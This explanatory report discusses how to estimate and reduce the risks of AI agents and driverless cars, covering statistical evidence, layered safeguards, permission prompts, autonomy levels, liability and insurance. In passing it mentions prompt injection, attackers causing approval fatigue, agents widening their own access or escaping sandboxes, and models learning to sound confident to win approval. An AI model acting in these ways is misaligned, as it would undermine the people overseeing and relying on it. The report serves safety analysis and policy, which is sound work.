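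Only four of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model isn't a substitute, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, depending on its tools, memory and permissions. The index's *Further Details* adds that of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only these four had published safety tests of the agent itself. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was also in that group but had no such tests published.

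University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls disclosure "dangerously lagging". The lag is well documented, but the danger is harder to establish because the index records only what companies publish. Some companies that don't publish their tests may still test thoroughly. The researchers didn't test any safeguards themselves. They asked every company for corrections, but companies behind only four of the 30 agents replied with substantive comments. The index also excludes agents that only write code, and it is nearly a year old. Since then, OpenAI, for example, has added the tests of hidden instructions in the table above.

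Test designers could learn what they have missed from reports of real incidents, but these reports also leave out a great deal. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, reviewed 59 public incidents in which agents did harm that their operators didn't intend. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause and only 12 per cent named the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Without the version, instructions and settings, another team can't rerun the task to check whether its own safeguard would have stopped the agent.

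## What evidence could show that a catastrophe is rare enough?

If a safeguard makes catastrophes very rare, a test of ordinary length will contain none, whether or not the safeguard has a hidden flaw. The operator then has to work out how much a test with no failures proves about the safeguard.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent carries out *n* independent actions, each with the same probability *p* of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

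(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If none of *n* actions fails, the 95 per cent upper limit on the risk of failure per action is about 3 / *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. An operator therefore needs about three million actions without a failure to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 in a million. If one action fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 / *n*, and the same claim needs about 4.7 million actions.

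A thousand busy users can reach three million actions in a month. Adding users provides more trials but also creates more chances of disaster, so it doesn't help show that disasters are rare enough. To show from its record that a disaster happens less than once a century at its present scale, a company needs about 300 years of operation at that scale without one.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but trials of copies of the same model aren't. If a million households' agents can all fail on the same day, each day is closer to one trial than to a million. Showing that such failures happen on fewer than one day in 100,000 would take 300,000 days without one, or about 820 years.

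### Why an update restarts much of the count

A clean record is evidence only about the model that produced it. An updated model is a different system with its own probability *p*, so strictly speaking the count of clean actions restarts at zero. Suppose a company replaces its model every month, after 100 million actions. Even after ten clean years, the record of any one version can't support a claim stronger than 1 in 33 million.

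That is too strict if the update changed very little, but nobody has a reliable way to tell how much of the old record still applies. A small change to a language model's training can alter its behaviour in situations that the developer never checked. A new use has the same effect as an update, even if the software stays the same, because the agent faces situations that the old record doesn't cover. For example, a million calendar bookings without a failure are weak evidence that the agent can make bank transfers safely.

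### What 271 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars have the most field data of any everyday autonomous system. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves against American drivers:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (humans: 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (humans: 77) | Reported crashes (humans: 190) |
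|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before release.

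At that time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or a death.

The second figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 could produce 3 crashes by chance, so the real reduction could be from about 85 to 99 per cent. Even an 85 per cent reduction is a large improvement, if the figure of 58 is right.

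Waymo chose the methods for its own comparison, although journals have reviewed them and the data are public. An independent study found similar results. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. They also had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in these crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo's cars drove few miles, their rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

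IIHS couldn't do the same for other companies, because they don't have to publish their mileage. Its researchers also had to read the crash reports and judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they counted only 22 per cent of 736. The institute's president warned that this system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. An insurance study over 25.3 million miles suggests that newer cars explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general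 and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars. (The insurer, Swiss Re, did that work with Waymo.)

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety expert, makes a different objection in the same Infobae article, that overall figures can hide unusual failures. A robotaxi that holds up an ambulance, as some did during San Francisco's power cut, doesn't appear in crash statistics.

### What the miles can't yet show about deaths

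Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars by late August 2026, none of them Waymo's fault. In two of them, a human driver or rider hit an empty Waymo from behind. The third happened in Dallas in August, after the mileage count ended. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car struck a pedestrian, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

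Waymo's two fatal collisions in 271.3 million miles put the upper limit on its rate at about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human death rate used by Kalra and Paddock. If only deaths that Waymo caused count, there are none and the limit falls to 1.1, but then the human rate should also leave out deaths that somebody else caused. Neither comparison is exact, because Kalra and Paddock's rate covers every kind of American road and counts deaths instead of collisions. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

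Data with so few serious crashes can also make Waymo's cars look dangerous. A report by researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans claims that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury is 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026) rejects this claim in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* and points out that a single crash makes up a third of the evidence. In that crash, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of them bumped an empty Waymo. If the claim rests on three crashes, chance alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo's cars or the ride-hail drivers are safer.

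Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because it has driven too little on them, and its cities get hardly any snow. Its safe miles on city streets gave no evidence about freeway construction zones, the hazard that led to California's freeway ban.

The miles are also very weak evidence about faults that affect the whole fleet at once, such as an update that makes every car misread red lights. For those faults, years of operation matter more than miles. Waymo has carried the public without drivers since 2020. Six years without a disaster of this kind can't rule out an average of one every two years, and the fleet was small for most of that time.

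### Starting from confidence in the engineering

The rule of three does not account for what engineers know about a system before it runs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses Bayes' rule to combine that knowledge with the driving record.

In a simplified version, engineers design a car to have a tenth of the human death rate. Before any driving, there is a 90 per cent chance that they succeeded, or odds of 9 to 1, and otherwise the car is as deadly as a human driver. About 76 million miles without a death raise the odds to 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, compared with the 275 million miles needed under the rule of three. A death is ten times as likely if the engineers failed, so one death cuts the odds to a tenth. It would then take about 235 million more miles without a death to restore the earlier odds.

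After an update, the earlier version's record could supply part of that starting confidence. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure of 90 per cent. If the company had started at 95 per cent, it wouldn't have needed to drive at all, so somebody other than the company should check where the figure came from.

### Why three layers may be little better than one

Operators usually combine several safeguards. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past a runtime check, a person's approval and a bank's fraud filter, and each misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, the proportion of dangerous actions that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

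Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses share one cause, such as a false account record that all three rely on. Engineers often estimate the total with the beta-factor model. If *k* layers each have miss rate *p*, and a share β of the misses is common to all of them, then

total miss rate ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*k*.

Here the shared cause contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, and the independent misses add 0.09³, or about 0.07 per cent. The total is about 1.1 per cent, eleven times worse than the first estimate. The formula also shows which improvement would help most:

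| Arrangement | Total miss rate |
|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared cause | 0.10% |
| Three layers, a tenth of misses shared | 1.07% |
| The same, with a fourth layer | 1.01% |
| Three layers, each missing only 5%, a tenth shared | 0.51% |
| Three layers, each missing 10%, a hundredth shared | 0.20% |

The fourth layer adds almost no protection because it misses the same cases as the other layers. Removing most of the shared causes of these misses reduces the risk more than halving every layer's miss rate would.

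Finding β requires testing the layers together, by sending the same dangerous actions through all of them and counting how many get past every one. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 0.1 per cent do takes about 3,000 dangerous actions with none getting through. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts was a small test of this kind, and the testers and the classifier missed the same commands somewhat more often than expected by chance.

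Even a careful measurement of β applies only to the kinds of action tested, and an attacker would aim for the shared weakness.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. It uses each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the request makes the model misbehave in a given way.

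This probability can be tiny and still measurable. A language model calculates a probability for every word it might produce next, so for one exact output, such as a particular delete command, a tester can multiply those probabilities without waiting for the command to appear. (This is harder if the model reasons in text first, because many lines of reasoning could lead to the same command.)

Suppose the worst of 10 requests has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing the command, the worst of 100 has a 1 in a million chance, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10 million requests would produce it one time in ten. Running the 1,000 test requests once each would almost certainly not have produced the command. The paper forecasts by fitting extreme-value distributions, the curves statisticians use for the largest values in a sample, such as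 the highest flood in a century.

The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the sample and that future requests resemble the tested ones. The paper expresses hope that this is true for many kinds of risk, and suggests drawing the test requests from past use or a small trial release. The second assumption is poor for prompt injection, because an attacker deliberately writes unusual requests. The paper also proposes tracking the highest elicitation probability during real use, to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. This would help most when a product's users or tasks change gradually.

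### Simulated crashes

A simulator can produce rare situations on demand. If another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 miles, a developer can simulate 10,000 such moments instead of 100 million miles of driving. Two crashes in those simulations would mean one crash of this type in about 50 million miles. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how realistic the simulator is and how accurately the developer knows how often cars cut in.

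*TeraSim* (2025) instead simulates ordinary traffic and lets crashes arise from it. In about 6,000 runs, the open-source driving system Autoware Universe crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate for an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact location of everything around it, so the test covered its planning but not its ability to detect objects. The high crash rate might mean that the planning is very poor or that the simulated traffic is harsher than real traffic. Driving the same software on real roads would show which, but would require a safety driver.

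Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes that people make, but a study of crashes between human drivers can't include new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

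### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the likelihood of disasters that have never happened and are too complicated to simulate as a whole. The method, which they developed for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, breaks a disaster into steps that are common enough to estimate separately.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose an update to a million bill-paying assistants could send payments to the wrong account because of a coding mistake (6 in 10,000 updates), bad training data (3 in 10,000) or sabotage (1 in 10,000). Any one of these is enough, so their probabilities add up to about 1 in 1,000. If the failure needed all three at once, an engineer would multiply the probabilities instead.

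An event tree works forwards from the faulty update. The staged release may catch it, then the runtime check, then an automatic halt. If the company releases 50 updates a year and each safeguard independently misses 10 per cent of such faults, the disaster happens

50 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00005 times a year,

or once in 20,000 years. If a tenth of the misses share a cause, the total miss rate is 1.07 per cent and the disaster happens about once in 1,900 years. With a loss of $2.5 billion each time, the average cost rises from $125,000 to $1.3 million a year. All these inputs are invented, and a real company would have trouble estimating several of them, above all the chance of sabotage.

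The assessment also covers only the paths that somebody thought to include. An engineer assessing robotaxis might have listed calls to a remote assistant as a safeguard. In the San Francisco power cut, those calls were part of the reason the cars stayed stopped at intersections.

### Safety cases

A safety case brings the different kinds of evidence together in one argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For one household's bill-paying assistant, the main claim might be that it can't lose more than $2,500 before the owner notices. This would need at least four smaller claims:

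- The bank refuses payments above the monthly limit. The evidence is a test of the bank's service.
- The assistant can't change the limit. The evidence is the list of its permissions.
- It can't get hold of other credentials. The evidence is an attempt by an outside tester to find some from inside the sandbox.
- The owner checks her statement every month. The evidence for this is probably weak.

None of these claims requires an estimate of how often the language model makes mistakes, and a new model would invalidate them only if it were better at escaping the sandbox. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, this is the most promising use of a safety case, because it relies on limits that people can test instead of a probability too small to measure.

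A driverless car can't avoid the probabilities this way, because it has to be able to drive fast near people. Waymo says its safety case, rather than its crash statistics, establishes before each release that its cars are safe enough. The company lists possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and tests the new software against those criteria. It later uses the crash statistics to check whether the process worked.

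A safety case depends on a complete list of hazards and an author willing to look for flaws in the case. Companies normally write their own, and a document can be persuasive even if it leaves out an awkward hazard. An outside reviewer paid to look for flaws in the argument would make it more credible, but the reviewer would need access to the evidence, not just a summary.

### Are these numbers false precision?

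Critics say multiplying guesses gives a figure that looks far more exact than it is. The space shuttle is a well-known case of a risk estimate that was far too low. After the *Challenger* accident of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some of its engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

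The chance that a risk calculation is wrong can also matter more than the risk it gives. Suppose a company calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has overlooked something that makes the true risk 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated figure. More precise arithmetic wouldn't change that overall risk.

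This is a strong objection to trusting a very small number, but not to making an estimate. A company that releases an agent has already decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it writes down a figure. If it does write one down, an outsider can challenge the 10 per cent miss rates or ask why the three layers should be independent. NASA's engineers could point to a specific disagreement with their managers because both had given numbers.

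Comparisons between options are also more reliable than the totals. The event tree's figure of 1,900 years is not reliable, but the conclusion that removing a shared cause helps more than adding a fourth layer would hold for a wide range of inputs. Giving a range, such as "between once in 50 years and once in 5,000", would discourage people from relying too much on one figure.

Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain with any method, and recommended pilot studies with regular reviews of the rules. For very large harms, a pilot that relied only on its safety record would have to grow slowly. After *n* actions without a disaster, the next *m* actions could still cause up to 3*m* / *n* disasters on average. To keep that below 0.1, a company could increase its total number of actions by only about 3 per cent before the next review. A company that doubles its use every few months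 therefore needs other evidence that the agent is safe, such as a tested limit on what it can access.

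## What do safeguards cost in usefulness, and who bears the cost?

Limiting an agent's access makes it safer partly by making it less useful. An assistant that can pay only five known companies can't pay an emergency plumber who isn't one of them.

Blocked and abandoned tasks are the easiest loss of usefulness to measure, because researchers can count them in a benchmark. CaMeL, for instance, cut the share of tasks an agent completed from 84 to 77 per cent. Waiting is harder to measure, because a prompt that takes five seconds to answer can hold up the agent for an hour if it appears while the user is at lunch.

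Checks that use a language model also need computing power, and one predictive gate multiplied the text processed on office tasks by about six. Auto mode's classifier adds much less, and since August 2026 Anthropic has not charged individual and team subscribers to Claude Code for it. Anthropic now pays for the check instead of these users, who might have turned it off to save money.

Staff who review an AI agent's requests lose privacy when their employer monitors them to make the company safer. To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, an employer can record how long they spend on each request, how often they disagree with the agent, and whether they catch deliberately planted errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest all three measures in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, but warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse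 the data to judge performance.

Finally, safeguards can keep useful agents from being sold. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, noted that technology companies had held back agents that could buy things on their own, because such an agent could drain a bank account. They also mention an agent that could help a blind person on a busy staircase. If the risk of a fall keeps that agent off the market, blind people lose its help, and no benchmark measures that loss.

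### The trade-off curve

Many checks have a threshold for how suspicious an action must look before they block it. Each threshold gives a miss rate and a false-block rate, and plotting one against the other gives the check's trade-off curve. A stricter setting only moves along the curve, so the check misses fewer dangerous actions and blocks more harmless ones. A better check, such as one that knows which files have a backup, moves the whole curve. Here are two invented checks:

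| Setting | Harmless actions blocked (both checks) | Dangerous actions missed (old check) | Dangerous actions missed (better check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.1% | 30% | 10% |
| Medium | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Strict | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |

The best setting depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a shopping assistant and an agent that runs a clinic's appointments, records and messages each take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A missed action costs the shopper $20, for returning something she didn't want, and a false block costs her $1 worth of time. At the clinic, a missed action costs $50,000, because it might wipe patient records, and a false block costs $5 while a receptionist checks it. The total costs, rounded, are:

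| Setting | Shopping, old check | Shopping, better check | Clinic, old check | Clinic, better check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | $70 | $30 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Medium | $120 | $106 | $50,500 | $15,500 |
| Strict | $1,003 | $1,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 |

The shopper should choose the lenient setting and the clinic the strict one. The better check at least halves the cost for each, and neither has to change its setting.

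Moving the old check from medium to strict prevents 0.8 misses and adds about 900 false blocks. This is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 1,125 times as bad as a false block. A miss is 20 times as bad for the shopper and 10,000 times as bad for the clinic.

The strict setting isn't always best for a clinic, though. Suppose one false block in 1,000 delays an urgent message to a patient and causes $50,000 of harm. The average false block then costs $55 and a miss only about 900 times as much, so medium becomes the best setting for the old check.

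Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, drew a similar curve for safeguards that involve the user, plotting the user's effort against security. They placed each kind of safeguard by judgement rather than measurement, and found none that combined little effort with strong protection. They recommend seeking a better trade-off between effort and security instead of arguing over the best point on the existing curve. One candidate they cite, RTBAS, asks for approval only when an action looks risky. In controlled experiments it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2 per cent, but none of the 21 products they reviewed in April 2026 had adopted it.

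A safeguard can sometimes make an agent more useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent look for ambiguities in a request and ask about them before it starts, while the user is still thinking about the task. In a study they cite, letting the agent ask questions raised its success on coding tasks with missing details by up to 74 per cent. A question such as "only the branches on your computer, or the shared ones too?" would also have prevented the overreach in Anthropic's example of the deleted branches.

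### What interruptions cost

Most of the field evidence on interruptions comes from Anthropic, which sells the product it measured. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the old default. This shows that removing most prompts removes most interruptions, but it gives little evidence of what people gained.

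Output is a better measure of usefulness. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted auto mode, people who used it completed about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). But users chose their own mode, and the most enthusiastic programmers may have switched first. The number of pull requests also doesn't show whether anyone needed the changes.

The benefit is clearest for work that runs while nobody is watching. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 pm, that it worked until 5 am, and that it left him three pull requests. Under the old default, it would have stopped at the first prompt after he went to bed. (Anthropic picked the customers in this account, so it contains no disappointed ones.)

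Few tasks were that long in an earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In January 2026, the typical stretch of work without human involvement lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in 1,000 lasted more than about 45 minutes. If most stretches are still that short, most of the time saved comes from a few long jobs. However, the prompts may have discouraged people from trying longer jobs.

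The same study found that new users let Claude Code run a whole session without approvals about 20 per cent of the time, while people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be so, but people didn't necessarily step in for safety. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

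### When people switch the safeguard off

According to Anthropic's figures from June 2026, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. Sixty-two per cent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. About half had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of the sessions that bypassed the checks may have run inside a sandbox, where skipping the prompts is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

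A strict safeguard can therefore let through more harm than a lenient one. Suppose a strict check misses 2 per cent of dangerous actions but annoys half its users into switching it off, while a lenient check misses 10 per cent and only 5 per cent of users switch it off. If both groups of users face the same dangers, then

strict: 0.5 × 2% + 50% = 51% of dangerous actions get through;

lenient: 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5% get through.

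A laboratory test of the two checks would rank them the other way round, because in the laboratory nobody switches anything off.

People can also leave a safeguard on and stop reading its prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that a guard has to use carefully. Its results come from a model of how reviewers tire, so they don't show how quickly real people tire. An attacker could exhaust a reviewer's attention on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

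An employer can lock the setting so that staff can't change it. Some employees might then run an agent on a personal laptop, where the employer has no safeguards. Gusto, the payroll company, instead adopted auto mode because, according to Anthropic, constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

If people tire of supervising agents, a developer could give the job to software, or could decline to build agents that need so much supervision. In their 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue for the second course in the most extreme case. They rank agents by how much the model controls:

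1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a developer wrote.
3. The model picks a tool and decides how to use it.
4. The model also decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes and runs new code, beyond limits that anyone set in advance.

Mitchell and colleagues call only the fifth level of autonomy fully autonomous, and they say nobody should build it. At the first four levels, the developer decides which functions exist and can leave out any that contact strangers. An agent at the fifth level can write the missing function itself, so no list of functions limits what it can do. They find many foreseeable harms at this level and no clear benefit that a less autonomous agent couldn't provide.

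*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), written as text for European standards bodies to reuse, also recommEnds that companies providing general-purpose models advise customers against using them to build highly autonomous systems, or even forbid it, because the safeguards of 2024 were inadequate. It defines autonomy as the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision.

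Those who favour automated checks reply that people are often not really in control. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, so requiring a person to approve everything could lead to more harm. Anthropic has warned policymakers against mandating approval for every action, saying this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. Microsoft similarly argued to the US standards agency NIST that agents should pass only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

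The 2026 paper by Mitchell and colleagues accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. The paper's remedy is better support for reviewers, who could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, and regularly do the work without AI. Nobody should review an agent's work if they benefit from its approval.

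Mitchell and colleagues add that bad reviewing can make agents worse. If a developer trains a model on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the model learns to sound confident. They describe this feedback loop as a possibility and haven't measured it.

The weakness of the paper's remedy is that breaks and practice take up working hours. The paper doesn't test whether they would bring reviewers' catch rate anywhere near the classifier's. It also cites early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

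Wang and colleagues defend human involvement on different grounds. They argue that a model can't infer a preference the user never expressed, however capable it becomes, and that an attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool a model that checks it. They also cite as strong evidence that all 21 products kept people involved and that none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. This third argument is weaker now, because four months later Anthropic made such a check the default in Claude Code. The point about unexpressed preferences still holds, but it justifies asking the user a few good questions rather than prompting them before every command.

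Both sides' cases are also weaker than they may appear. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. But those people had independent evidence and strong reason to pay attention, and someone approving an agent's fortieth command often has neither. On the other side, Anthropic's experiment didn't test rested experts guarding their own systems.

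Specifying what an agent is free to do resolves much of the dispute. A coding agent in a good sandbox can write and run new code all day, but it can't remove the sandbox. It would count as fully autonomous on one reading of the five levels but not on another, because somebody set its limits in advance. Gipiškis and colleagues also allow that a weaker but reliable model, or a fixed program, could supervise the agent. So an operator could, without contradiction, automate routine approvals and still refuse to let any agent widen its own access. That refusal makes agents only slightly less useful, because they rarely need to change their own limits to do their work.

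The harder disagreement is about rare actions that nobody can undo. An engineer at Gusto who normally uses auto mode told Vorwerck that he checks every step by hand when he works on live systems. Bainbridge's problem applies here too, because if people review only one action in 10,000, they will be out of practice when they have to review it.

### Why developers may spend too little

The people an agent harms are often not its customers. When Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance in San Francisco, the patient may never have been a Waymo customer. Customers notice each time a safeguard wrongly blocks an action, but the harm that a stricter check would have prevented may fall on a stranger. A developer that accepts more false blocks to protect strangers could lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

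A developer has even less incentive to guard against a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $2 billion sells an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Average loss per year without the safeguard | Average saving from the safeguard | Worth $10 million? |
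|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $100 million | $50 million | yes |
| The company, if it has to pay all it can | $2 million | $1 million | no |

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the damages a court might order. Fear for its reputation doesn't solve the problem, because the company would lose at most $2 billion even if every customer left. Its managers may still buy the safeguard because they don't want to hurt anyone, but on these figures they have no financial reason to.

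### Europe's new liability rules

Liability law can move some of the cost back to the developer. The European Union's new rules on defective products apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*). Under these rules, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026).

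Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) sets out several changes that matter for agents:

- Software counts as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software from outside commercial activity is exempt.
- A manufacturer is still liable if a hacker exploited a weakness in the product. A developer could therefore probably not escape liability for a prompt injection by blaming the attacker.
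- A manufacturer can't defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, if the cause was an update or the lack of a necessary safety update.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply.

The last change could help a lot, because ordinary users cannot see the logs that show why an agent acted as it did.

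But only individuals can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. If an agent sent a patient the wrong dosage instructions, the patient could claim for the resulting injury. The clinic couldn't claim under these rules for its deleted records, nor could PocketOS for its database. A household whose assistant paid a fraudster would probably get nothing, since money sent to the wrong account is neither an injury nor damaged property.

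Agents already on sale remain under the old rules. But Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new ones, and most agents get updates often. Member states must also write the rules into national law, and by June 2026 only Hungary had done so. Ireland still hadn't published a draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

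Businesses harmed by an agent have to rely on contracts and national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products too. It expects to report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

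The new European rules also remove the financial caps on liability. That gives a large developer more reason to prevent a large accident, but it makes no difference to a company with too few assets to pay damages.

### Insurance and audits

Insurance can make a developer or operator pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose an insurer covers a business for up to $1 million of damage by its agent, and charges $20,000 a year, or $8,000 if the agent can't reach the backups. The business saves $12,000 a year by keeping the agent away from its backups. The insurer also sees claims from many customers, so it can learn which safeguards reduce losses. Public incident records can't show this.

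Insurance works for losses that happen often and separately. If 10,000 customers each pay $20,000 a year, the insurer collects $200 million. If they all use the same model and a faulty update makes it wipe their databases on the same day, at a loss of $1 million each, the insurer owes $10 billion. A careful insurer would exclude such events from its policies or limit how many users of one model it covers, so the worst losses would remain uninsured. Insurance can also make a business careless if its premium doesn't depend on its safeguards.

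Nuclear power has the same problem. Under America's Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957, reactor operators must carry private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute, up to a limit on their total liability. A similar pool for AI developers would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safeguards. It would be harder to set up because new agents appear every week and their risks change with each update, whereas a regulator can count reactors.

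Under mandatory audits, the approach of Illinois's SB 315, an auditor can check before any harm occurs whether an agent's credentials give it access to the backups, and can repeat the developer's own tests. This doesn't depend on whether the company could pay for a disaster. The cost is hardest on small developers, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. If an audit covered only a safety check's miss rate, a developer could pass by making the check so strict that customers switch it off. The auditor should therefore also ask how many customers leave it on.
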